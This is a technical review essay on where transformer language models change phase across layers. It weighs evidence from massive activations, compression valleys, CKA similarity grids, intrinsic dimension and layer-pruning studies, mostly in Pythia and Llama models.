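In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that massive activations cause both the valley and the sinks. They measured six models on 7,500 school maths problems. In most of them, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. At the same depth, entropy collapsed and the sink rate rose sharply. Gemma 7B reached a similar imbalance by starting with long vectors and shortening all except the first. The pattern also appeared in models with 70 to 120 billion weights.

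Their theorem shows why entropy has to fall. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the others, and write

$$M = \lVert x_0\rVert^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2, \qquad a = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ne 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. The number $a$ measures alignment. It is 0 if every other vector is at right angles to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line.

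The largest eigenvalue, $\sigma_1^2$, is the most squared length that the tokens have along any single direction. It must therefore be at least as large as the amount along the first token's own direction. The first token contributes all of its squared length there, and each other token contributes $\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$, so

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR.$$

The eigenvalues add up to $M+R$. Dividing by this total, and writing $c = M/R$, gives a lower limit on the largest share:

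$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c+a}{c+1}.$$

The entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. As long as $p$ is at least $1/r$, a larger first share can only lower this maximum. The entropy therefore satisfies

$$H \le -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

Suppose the first token's squared length is 1,000 times the sum of the others', none of the others align with it, and the rank is 100. Then $p = 1000/1001$, and the three terms are about 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. The entropy is at most 0.0125 nats, whereas 100 equal directions would give 4.61. With 99 other tokens of equal length, the first vector would need to be about 315 times as long as each of them. That ratio is well within the range that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed.

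In Pythia-410M, the limit was loose in the early layers but nearly equal to the measured entropy in the compressed layers, where leaving out the alignment term made little difference. The length of the first token's vector therefore almost completely determines the depth of the valley in this model.

### Removing the massive activation

The theorem shows that massive activations are sufficient to cause compression. To test whether the valley would form without them, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the MLP's addition to the first token at the layer where the massive activation forms. The other tokens kept their MLP outputs, and attention ran normally.

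When the step that forms massive activations was removed at the first layer of Llama-3-8B, entropy stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate dropped from between 0.85 and 1 to zero. The length of the first token's vector stayed within a factor of two of the others'. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations form in more than one step, so removing one step only partly reduced the compression, while removing all of them eliminated it.

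The units are uncertain, because the plots label the same quantity "normalized entropy". If 0.5 means half a bit, the tokens are still highly compressed after the intervention, since two equally weighted directions would give 1 bit. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, the entropy is about half its maximum. Either way, the massive activation causes most of the drop.

The link with attention sinks is weaker. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues acknowledge that sinks sometimes persist after the compression ends. Sun and colleagues found that changing how a model normalizes its vectors can suppress massive activations while preserving the sinks. Massive activations may help many current models form sinks, but a transformer can form sinks without a compression valley.

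### Three phases of mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the model into three phases according to where massive activations appear and disappear. In the first, up to about 20% of the depth, broad attention mixes information between tokens. In the second, from 20% to 85%, the massive activation compresses the representation and attention sinks limit further mixing. In the last 15%, the lengths of the token vectors become more equal, entropy rises, and many heads attend to the current or preceding token.

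| Functional boundary | Relative depth | What happens to the token vectors nearby | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No clear value | Massive activation appears | From the first layer to about 0.2 |
| Middle | Mostly 0.5 to 0.7 | The other tokens' vectors begin to lengthen, but the valley continues | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Last | About 0.85 to 0.9 | Token lengths become more equal | About 0.85 |
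| | | Late blocks cancel the massive activation | About 0.94 to 1 |

The beginning of the valley is a poor marker for the end of detokenization. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activation appears in the second layer, but Busigin and Pinter found that the pieces of a six-piece word don't come together until about layer 6. In Pythia-410M, the massive activation appears at layer 5, after the model has joined two-piece words at layer 3. The valley therefore begins before detokenization ends in Llama 2 7B, and possibly after it ends in Pythia-410M.

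The Llama result also suggests that attention keeps moving useful information after the supposed mixing phase. A head counts as a sink if it gives 30% of its attention to the first token, which leaves up to 70% for the rest of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measure how evenly each head spreads its attention, and this falls sharply after the early layers. But a head that attends to a single important word scores low on this measure while still moving information. Csordás and colleagues found that layers keep affecting later tokens until about halfway through the model, which is hard to reconcile with mixing that largely stops 20% of the way through.

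The middle boundary falls inside the valley. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions, accuracy in sufficiently large models stayed nearly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose steeply. The tuned lens gave similar results in the three models they tried. They suggest that accuracy rises late because the MLPs must first process the compressed signal. They don't count this rise as the start of a new phase, because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there.

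This is a consistent way to define phases, but it leaves out the functional boundary with the best evidence. That boundary may still have some geometric sign, since the average length of the other tokens' vectors starts to rise at 40% to 60% of the depth, where accuracy also begins to improve. Entropy stays low, though, because the first token's vector is still much longer.

The last boundary matches best. Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the depth, which is also where Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues begin their final phase. The two could have a common cause, because the larger MLP outputs in the final layers could lengthen the other tokens' vectors until the first token's vector no longer dominates. In a 1,024-token prompt, for example, a first vector only ten times as long as the others would account for about 9% of the total squared length.

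However, the 85% is a rounded figure for several models, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues didn't count prediction neurons in those models. The position also depends on which event marks the end of the valley. Sun and colleagues list the blocks that cancel the massive activation in seven models, and none comes before 94% of the depth. In a 32-layer model, 85% of the depth would put the boundary at layer 27, while cancellation would put it at layer 30 or later.

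### Are compressed layers better at representing meaning?

If low entropy marked a stage of feature building, the layers in the valley should represent meaning well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32 embedding tasks on larger models and found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the depth, 10% to 20% above those of early and late layers. Probes for the answers to multiple-choice questions also did best in the middle. The researchers argue that compression helps such tasks by discarding detail they don't need, which the late layers must restore to generate text.

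The match in depth only weakly supports this argument. Their second phase covers 65% of the model, so a peak at a random layer would fall inside it about two-thirds of the time.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They gave models a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence that reused many of the original's words but changed its meaning. A layer succeeded if it placed the original and the paraphrase closer together than either was to the third sentence. With vectors averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped at 40% to 60% of the depth, near the bottom of the valley and the start of the rise, then recovered in later layers. Classification and retrieval scores also dipped, and the best layers were usually among the last few.

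The averaging may have contributed to this dip. If the first of 20 token vectors is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the other 19 together can turn the average by at most about one degree. The averages for any two texts would then point in almost the same direction, and comparisons would depend on tiny differences. When Rizwan and colleagues used only the last token's vector, success mostly levelled off or rose slowly in the same layers.

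This can't explain all their results, though. An embedding model with bidirectional attention had a similar dip in performance even though its entropy stayed roughly constant. So performance can fall in the middle layers without a compression valley, just as BERT's middle layers can do well without one.

A deep valley doesn't seem necessary for predicting text, either. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models whose middle layers use fewer components of the residual stream than the early and late ones. These models had less of the usual collapse in the middle and predicted text slightly better than ordinary models with the same number of weights. With 2 billion weights, their loss was 2.726, compared with 2.751 for the ordinary model.

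### What the first token can show about the others

In a decoder-only model, the first token can't receive information from later tokens. If every prompt begins with the same special token, then at each layer the vector at that position is the same for every text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the valley begins at the same layer in a given model even when the prompts differ, so that layer, like a count of prediction neurons, doesn't depend on the text.

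Functional boundaries depend on the text, since determiners become predictable at earlier layers than content words and short words take fewer layers to assemble than long ones. An event that occurs at the same layer for every text can't shift with these differences.

The entropy could also hardly change even if the representation of the other tokens were completely reorganized in the middle of the model. In the example with a limit of 0.0125 nats, if all 99 other vectors pointed along a single line at right angles to the first, the entropy would be about 0.0079 nats. If they then spread evenly over 99 directions, it would rise to 0.0125 nats, a change of only a thousandth of the possible range.

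Real valleys are not always that extreme. As Skean and colleagues replaced more tokens with repeats of others in the prompt, entropy in Pythia-410M's middle layers fell sharply. So the text can affect how deep the valley is, even if it has little effect on where the valley begins.

The entropy calculation also uses the vectors before normalization, while the attention and MLP blocks receive them afterward. In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues studied, normalization rescales every token's vector to a standard length. For the first token, this leaves a nearly constant vector with only a few large components, which they compare to an extra set of model parameters. Computing entropy after normalization would give the first token no more weight than any other. Leaving the first token out would show more directly whether the rest of the prompt is compressed.

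The massive activation matters to the other tokens because their attention heads can use it as a sink. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that setting just the few largest values to zero makes a trained model collapse. In the same study, models were given a separate, protected stream for their predictions, and massive activations formed there too.

But a model that learns to depend on these values during training may not have needed to. Sun and colleagues report that changes to a model's design can suppress either massive activations or sinks without making it worse at predicting text. Such models could be used to test whether the functional stages depend on the valley. The stages would not depend on it if, in a model without massive activations, prediction neurons still appeared halfway through and suppression neurons still took over near the end.

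## Blocks of similar layers

Matrix entropy and intrinsic dimension each give one number per layer, so a phase boundary can appear only as a bend in a curve. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares layers in pairs. Scoring every pair gives a square grid, in which a run of similar layers forms a block of high scores on the diagonal. The edges of a block can suggest a phase boundary where there is none, because a few unusual texts can create a block, and so can a model that changes steadily from its first layer to its last.

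### How CKA compares two layers

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. In the linear version, one stacks the vectors of the same $n$ texts as the rows of a matrix $X$ for one layer and $Y$ for the other, and subtracts each layer's average vector. The tables $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then hold the dot product of every pair of texts, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

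$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Suppose one layer separates four texts by topic only, and a later layer separates them by topic and tense.

| Text | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 1 | (1, −1) |
| C | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| D | −1 | (−1, −1) |

The three sums are 16, 16 and 32, so CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66), or 0.71. If the tense component were three times as large, CKA would fall to 0.11, and if it were 0.3 times as large, CKA would rise to 0.996. The later layer holds the same information in all three cases.

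Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that CKA depends on how large the distances between texts are, not just on their order. CKA can therefore drop at a layer where every text keeps the same neighbours and information imbalance does not change.

Directions with a large variance dominate the score. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the variances along the main directions of the two clouds, and $u_i$ and $w_j$ are lists of length 1 that give the texts' relative positions along them, the same formula becomes

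$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot w_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

When one direction holds nearly all the variance in both layers, only the term for that direction matters.

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found large blocks in the CKA grids of image networks, and the layers in each block shared one dominant direction. Their follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), traced that direction to a small group of images with very long vectors. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another. When they left out the most extreme 10% of images, the blocks vanished in all three runs of a 164-layer network, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. They also trained networks that had no blocks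 and performed just as well on new images.

Massive activations could have a similar effect in language models. Suppose 3 of 128 texts end in a token with a massive activation, so that their vectors are nearly identical and 100 times as long as the rest. If two layers both had these three long vectors, the CKA between them would be close to 1 even if they arranged the other 125 texts in unrelated ways.

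### Blocks from steady change

Neighbouring layers are also similar by construction, because each layer usually adds little to the residual stream compared with what is already there. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between some neighbouring late layers and connects them with this residual design.

A hypothetical 32-layer model illustrates the effect on a grid. Each layer writes one new, independent component to the stream, always with the same variance, so no layer differs in kind from any other. The CKA between layer $\ell$ and a later layer $m$ is then exactly $\sqrt{\ell/m}$.

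| | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Layer 8 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Layer 16 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Layer 24 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Layer 32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |

All pairs among layers 21 to 32 score above 0.8, so a colour plot would show a large bright square at the end and a dark strip at the start. The square's boundary would depend on the colour scale or the reader's eye. If only scores above 0.9 looked bright, the square would start at layer 26 instead.

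A real border should show up as an unusually large change between two neighbouring rows of the grid. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026), a paper about faster text generation, measures this change directly. If $M_\ell$ is the row of scores for layer $\ell$, the transition score is

$$\delta_\ell = \lVert M_{\ell+1} - M_\ell\rVert,$$

and its peaks mark the boundaries. In the imaginary model, this score falls steadily from 0.78 after the first layer to 0.06 before the last, with no peak in between.

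Some networks have a clear boundary between blocks. In a 12-layer model that generates data by filling in masked positions, *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.938 between layers 4 and 5 but 0.162 between layers 5 and 6. Layers 6 to 12 are almost identical, with an average CKA of 0.998, while the average across the boundary is 0.060. Steady change couldn't produce this drop, although a few extreme vectors appearing at layer 6 might. By contrast, *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a layer-similarity grid that is brightest along the diagonal and interprets it as smooth change through the layers.

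### The grids from Lad and colleagues

Lad and colleagues added CKA grids for 14 of their 16 models to the 2025 revision of their paper. They computed the grids from the last-token vectors of Pile passages of up to 512 tokens, in batches of 128. They describe the grids as block-like, and take the blocks as a sign that neighbouring layers do the same kind of computation and that this computation changes in stages.

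However, they don't count the blocks, give the layers where the blocks begin and end, or compare those layers with the boundaries of the four stages. Their description would fit a grid with two blocks or five. The colour scales also differ between models. The scale for GPT-2 XL runs from 0 to 1, while the one for GPT-2 large starts at 0.6, so a score of 0.7 is most of the way up the first scale but a quarter of the way up the second.

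Lad and colleagues avoided a common error by using an unbiased version of CKA, which leaves out each text's product with itself. Without this correction, two unrelated sets of 128 random vectors with 4,096 components would score about 0.97, because each vector's product with itself is far larger than its products with the others. But Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of correction in their follow-up, and a few images still produced whole blocks. Lad and colleagues don't report grids that exclude the most extreme texts, or any for untrained models.

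They also connect the blocks with the models' robustness to losing a layer. The two findings are consistent but may have the same simple cause. If a layer adds little to the residual stream, its output resembles its input and deleting it does little damage, whether or not the model has stages.

The evidence would be stronger if an edge found in the grid were also found by another method. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) uses CKA to detect change points and reports that these layers are the most susceptible to change during fine-tuning.

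In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They compared the next-token distributions of every pair of layers, and separately skipped or repeated every run of consecutive layers while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Both methods gave boundaries at layers 6 and 25. Accuracy collapsed when they skipped or repeated a run that crossed layer 6. The layers after 25 had similar distributions, and skipping layers there did little harm.

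This is one of the few cases where a similarity grid and an intervention agree on particular layers. But both methods are functional, because the grid compares predictions rather than the shape of a cloud. The first boundary may also have little to do with stages. Westerhoff and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 6 is the seventh layer, which is where Sun and colleagues found that the massive activation appears in this model. Skipping or repeating that layer could do damage by disturbing the massive activation. The second boundary, at a relative depth of 0.69, is at the late end of the range for the middle boundary.

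### Two accounts with three phases

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) divide the layers into feature extraction, compression and specialization. They studied GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and RoBERTa, whose tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens. For each layer, they fitted the linear map that best turns its input vectors into its output vectors. They then counted the directions that the map transmits with at least a tiny fraction of its greatest strength, and called this count the effective rank.

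In the 12-layer GPT-2, with layers numbered from 0, the effective rank drops from 728 at layer 2 to 323 at layer 3, then rises a little at every layer to 756 at layer 11. The drop, at a relative depth of about 0.25, is the only sharp boundary in the measurements, so any boundary between compression and specialization has to fall within the gradual rise. The paper's table also gives the layers finer labels, such as "Syntax Analysis" and "Semantic Core", but those come from earlier research, much of it on BERT.

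Fu and colleagues computed the CKA grid using a score that falls as two vectors move apart, instead of the dot product. They write that the grid clearly separates the three phases and allows them to be identified automatically, but they don't describe a procedure for identifying them or say which layers the borders fall between. According to one caption, the similarity between neighbouring layers peaks at the borders, where it should be lowest.

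The compression starting at layer 3 appeared every time they resampled the texts, and it remained when they changed the threshold for counting a direction. Depending on the threshold, the count at layer 3 ranged from 64 to 507, while the first two layers stayed near 763. The drop is therefore repeatable, but they didn't run an untrained model to test whether training produces it. When they fitted the maps after a nonlinear transformation of the vectors, the effective rank stayed high throughout and most of the compression disappeared, so even the one sharp edge may depend on the choice of a linear measure.

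In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) describe three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They gave 150 short prompts to GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged the token vectors at each layer, and measured the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third.

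The paper reports that the borders fall at the same relative depths in all three models, but it defines them that way. The first phase ends at a quarter of the depth and the second at three quarters, rounded down to a whole layer. That puts the borders at layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5. The paper doesn't describe searching for the cut points that best fit each model's curve, so these borders aren't evidence for or against any functional boundary.

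Pandey and colleagues' control with untrained weights is more useful. Without training, similarity between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so high similarity evidently doesn't require learned stages. Training lowers similarity more at some layers than at others, so a dip below the untrained level is better evidence of a change than a block of high similarity is. They also say that the three phases persist across different methods of projecting the vectors for plotting, but they calculate the similarities without any projection, so changing the method couldn't have changed the result.

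They do estimate one depth from data, the point where the vectors for an ambiguous word such as "bank" begin to separate according to context. For GPT-2 they put it at about 22% of the depth, but elsewhere they say the separation starts at about layer 5 of 12, which is 42%. The figure caption for this result also refers to "mock data", so I would not rely on either number.

### The same computation over more layers

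All these comparisons assume that a quarter of the way through a 12-layer model corresponds to a quarter of the way through a 48-layer one. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why this might be so in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. To explain why a sentence and its translation have similar vectors in the middle layers of a multilingual model, they studied artificial languages for which they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly.

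Each sentence is generated from a hidden tree. The symbol at the top becomes a pair of symbols, each of those becomes another pair, and four rounds of this produce 16 tokens. Two languages share the tree's upper rules, which represent meaning, but have different lower rules, which represent vocabulary and surface grammar.

The best predictor for such a language first goes up the tree, inferring increasingly abstract symbols from the tokens so far, and then comes down towards the next token. With $L$ levels, this takes $L-1$ steps up and $L$ steps down, or seven steps in total for four levels. Doshi and colleagues built theoretical networks that carry out one step per layer and compared them with trained 8-layer transformers. They measured the information imbalance between sentences and their translations at each layer. In both kinds of network, the translations were most alike in the middle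 layers. A linear map from the trained transformers' vectors could also recover the expected intermediate results at roughly the expected layers.

The algorithm has one natural turning point, where it stops going up the tree and starts coming down. With four levels, this happens after three of seven steps, at a relative depth of 0.43, and with more levels this depth approaches 0.5. Lad and colleagues put the middle boundary close to this point. Nothing in the algorithm matches the first or last boundary as neatly, because the other steps differ only in which level they handle.

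When Doshi and colleagues trained transformers with more layers than the algorithm needs, the similarity profile kept its general shape and stretched to fill the extra layers. If real language models behave like this, relative depth is the right scale for comparing models with different numbers of layers. A result at layer 6 of 12 should reappear near layer 24 of 48.

However, models that differ in other ways may not line up. In the same artificial languages, some transformers learned a shortcut that goes up the tree step by step and then predicts the next token in a single final step. In these transformers, translations were most alike in the second-to-last layer instead of the middle. Which method a transformer learned depended on the amount of training text and how often the text mixed the two languages. So two models with the same number of layers can reach the same turning point at very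 different depths.

Matching layers by relative depth aligns models within a family only roughly. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello measured three Pythia models and found that intrinsic dimension peaks at relative depths up to 0.17 apart, which is more than five layers in a 32-layer model. The method fails to align Pythia with OPT, whose peaks come later. The positions of some events may not scale with the number of layers at all. For example, if the last block always cancels the massive activation, the cancellation happens in the last twelfth of a 12-layer model but the last forty-eighth of a 48-layer one.

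The theory also suggests a way to look for blocks without the effect of steady change. Much of the information in a layer is carried forward by the stream, so Doshi and colleagues subtract whatever a linear map can predict from the previous layer and call the remainder layerwise novelty. At most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainders were more alike across translations than the full vectors were. Doshi and colleagues didn't compare the remainders of different layers. A CKA grid of those remainders would show whether neighbouring layers add similar information, which is closer to what a functional stage means than whether they hold similar information.

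## Pythia-6.9B measured both ways

Comparing measurements within one model avoids having to match layers between models. Pythia-6.9B is the best candidate because both functional and geometric studies include it. Cheng and colleagues, Cheng and Antonello, and Lad and colleagues all used the same weights, trained on the Pile with repeated documents removed. The model has 32 layers, and the published figures follow in order of depth.

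| Measure | Layer or range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compression begins | 1 to 6 | General proportion (up to 20%) |
| Model has joined two-piece words | 3 | This model |
| Determiners first become the top guess (tuned lens) | About 5 | This model |
| Model has joined four-piece words | 6 | This model |
| ID peak starts | 6 or 7 | Range for four models, including this one |
| Intrinsic dimension is highest | 13 | This model |
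| Activations best predict fMRI recordings | 13 or 14 | This model |
| One-token factual answers first become the top guess | About 15 | This model |
| Functional midpoint | 16 | General proportion (50%) |
| ID peak is mostly over | 20 | Range for four models, including this one |
| Content words first become the top guess | About 20 | This model |
| First tokens of longer answers become the top guess | About 25 | This model |
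| Prediction neurons are most common | 27 | General proportion (85%) |
| Compression ends | 27 | General proportion (85%) |
| Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons | From 29 | General proportion (last 10%) |

Lad and colleagues plot neuron counts, entropy and probe accuracy for Pythia-6.9B, but they give the depths of the stage boundaries only for their models as a group. All the figures from the four-stage scheme therefore come from general proportions. "Around the midpoint" could reasonably mean 45% to 55% of the depth, or roughly layers 14 to 18.

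The midpoint may also be unusually hard to place in Pythia. Lad and colleagues found that the KL divergence between intermediate and final predictions falls less steeply and less smoothly in Pythia than in GPT-2. Cheng and Antonello describe Pythia's shift towards prediction as gradual.

Some evidence supports converting proportions into layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of one model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one. The best matches lay along a diagonal, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers.

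The start of the compression valley is especially uncertain. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues write that the massive activation typically appears within the first six layers, but they name the layer for only one Pythia model, the smaller Pythia-410M.

Both figures are 85% of the model's 32 layers, so they appear to match exactly at layer 27. The match adds no information from Pythia-6.9B beyond the two general proportions.

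CKA doesn't add a firm boundary either. Pythia-6.9B is one of the two models for which Lad and colleagues show no CKA grid. Cheng and Antonello made one, and write that the break near the ID peak in OPT-1.3B generally appears in their other models too, but they call its position approximate and don't give its layer in Pythia.

### Inside the peak, at neither edge

The functional midpoint, at layer 16, falls inside the ID peak, which covers about 14 of the 32 layers. The midpoint comes nine or ten layers after the peak starts, three layers after its maximum and four layers before it ends.

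Whether geometry marks the middle boundary therefore depends on which part of the peak we use as the landmark. The peak starts much too early. Its maximum and end are seven layers apart, but each is close enough to the midpoint that a generous reader might accept either.

A different functional measurement can produce a better match. In this model, the tuned lens first gives determiners as its top guess within two layers of the start of the peak, one-token factual answers within two layers of the maximum, and content words at about the layer where the peak ends. These matches support three incompatible accounts, in which prediction begins when the dimension starts to rise, when it is highest, or when it has nearly finished falling.

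Cheng and colleagues treat the whole peak as the place where processing changes. This reasonably describes a gradual transition, but a 14-layer region can't locate a boundary to within a few layers.

### How often chance would agree

A 32-layer model has 31 gaps between neighbouring layers where a boundary could fall. A boundary placed at random has a 16% chance (5 in 31) of falling within two gaps of a given landmark. With three well-separated landmarks, the chance of falling within two gaps of at least one is 48% (15 in 31).

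| Allowed distance | One landmark chosen beforehand | Start, maximum or end of Pythia's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gap | 10% | 29% |
| 2 gaps | 16% | 48% |
| 3 gaps | 23% | 65% |

In the last column, the landmarks are at layers 7, 13 and 20. The midpoint, at layer 16, is not within the allowed two gaps of any of them. Allowing three gaps would match it to the maximum at layer 13, but a random boundary would then match one of the landmarks about two times in three.

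Having several functional measurements makes a chance match more likely still. If four independent functional boundaries fell at random, at least one would be within two gaps of the start, maximum or end 93% of the time:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{16}{31}\right)^4 \approx 0.93.$$

These figures are probably too low for the middle boundary, because neither landmarks nor boundaries fall at random over the whole model. Researchers look for the middle boundary near the centre, and the dimension often peaks there too. If the boundary fell at random among the 16 central gaps, it would be within two gaps of a landmark near the centre 31% of the time.

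Testing more models quickly makes a coincidence less likely if the landmark is chosen beforehand and stays the same. Two independent models would both match it by chance only 2.6% of the time. If researchers could pick whichever of the three landmarks fitted best in each model, five models would have to match to make the probability that low. Different sizes of Pythia would not count as independent models.

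### What a fair test needs

Before looking at any curves, the researchers would have to fix a rule for locating each boundary and decide how close the two boundaries must be to count as the same. For example, the geometric boundary could be the layer of highest dimension, and the functional boundary could be the layer where the number of prediction neurons rises fastest.

Fixed rules still need checking on models outside the test, because they can fail as badly as the KL rule that Hu and colleagues tried.

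A rule also has to be able to find no boundary. Suppose a measurement rises by one unit at each of 32 layers, with no sudden change anywhere, and a program looks for the best way to replace the line with two flat steps. The squared error of a flat step covering $n$ layers is

$$\frac{n(n^2-1)}{12}.$$

The total error is smallest, at 680, when each step covers 16 layers. One flat line through all 32 layers gives an error of 2,728, so the two steps explain 75% of the variation. The program has therefore found a seemingly convincing boundary at the midpoint of a line that has none. It would put the boundary in the same place for any two measurements that rise steadily, even if they were unrelated.

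The test therefore needs a null model of smooth change, to show what the same procedure would find in curves with no boundaries. One way is to fit a smooth curve with as many adjustable values as the two steps have (three, counting the position of the cut), and to count a boundary only if the steps fit clearly better. Applying the procedure to untrained models would show whether the network's architecture alone can produce a boundary.

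Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues correlated the layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in matrix entropy, rather than the two curves themselves, and got an average of −0.9. This method removes any agreement due only to steady trends, and it suits abrupt events such as the appearance of a massive activation, but it works less well for two smooth humps. In the earlier example of two cosine curves that peak two layers apart, the correlation between the changes is almost the same as between the curves.

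The two kinds of measurement should also use the same tokens. The figures in the table come from a mixture of Pile passages, Wikipedia articles, factual questions and school maths problems, and the neuron counts use no text.

Using the same tokens would also allow a much sharper test on Pythia-6.9B. Researchers could sort the passages by whether the model is about to predict a determiner or a content word and estimate the dimension separately for each group. If the end of the peak marks the start of prediction, it should come about 15 layers earlier for the determiner group. A shift near that size would be far larger than the uncertainty about where the peak ends. If the peak ended at the same layer for both groups, either the dimension would not be tracking the prediction or the tuned lens would be detecting determiners too early.

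Functional and geometric boundaries could also be compared across Pythia's training checkpoints. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, the compression valley and attention sinks emerge together at around step 1,000 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. Cheng and Antonello found that the layer of highest dimension in Pythia-6.9B was still changing after that. The two geometric phases therefore form separately, and a functional boundary could follow one without the other. Counting prediction neurons in each checkpoint would take little compute because it needs only the weights. If the layer where these neurons appear shifted along with the layer of highest dimension, that would be stronger evidence of a shared boundary than a match in the final model alone.

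### Removing layers inside and outside the ID peak

All these comparisons would still be correlational. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers inside and outside the ID peak. They also mention two studies of pruning, which permanently removes parts of a trained model, usually to make it smaller and faster. They consider the results fully in line with their own, but neither study includes a Pythia model or measures intrinsic dimension.

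Lad and colleagues included Pythia-6.9B in their single-layer deletions. But the middle layers that tolerate deletion cover both the ID peak and layers after it, so the damage from deletion doesn't distinguish the peak.

They also ran each of five consecutive layers twice, the opposite of deleting them. In Pythia-6.9B and four other models, repeating layers from the second half made the final prediction more certain than in the normal model. Unlike deleting a single layer, repeating layers has different effects in the two halves of a model. But the second half of Pythia contains both the last few layers of the peak and all the layers after it, so this result doesn't separate the two either.

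Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole blocks of layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they compared the last token's vector where it enters the block with the same token's vector where it leaves:

$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right).$$

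The distance is 0 if the block leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns it 90 degrees. They removed the block with the smallest distance, then briefly retrained the model to correct the mismatch where the block had been. The smallest distances were mostly in the deeper layers, excluding the last one.

MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of random guessing. The drop came after about 20% of the layers were removed in Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45% to 55% in Llama-2 models.

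Cheng and colleagues measured the ID peak of only one model in this group, Mistral-7B. It has 32 layers, so 35% is about 11 layers. If the removed block ended just before the last layer, it would run from layer 21 to layer 31, and removing any more would cut into the peak. So accuracy may have collapsed just when pruning reached the end of the peak. This would be good evidence if it happened in other models too, but a single match could easily be chance, and the collapse comes at very different points in the other families. Measuring where the peak ends in each of the pruned models would test the idea directly.

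In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) scored each layer of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 models as one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output. They called this score Block Influence and removed the layers with the lowest values. When they deleted layers one at a time, the ones that mattered least were again mostly in the middle and later parts of the models.

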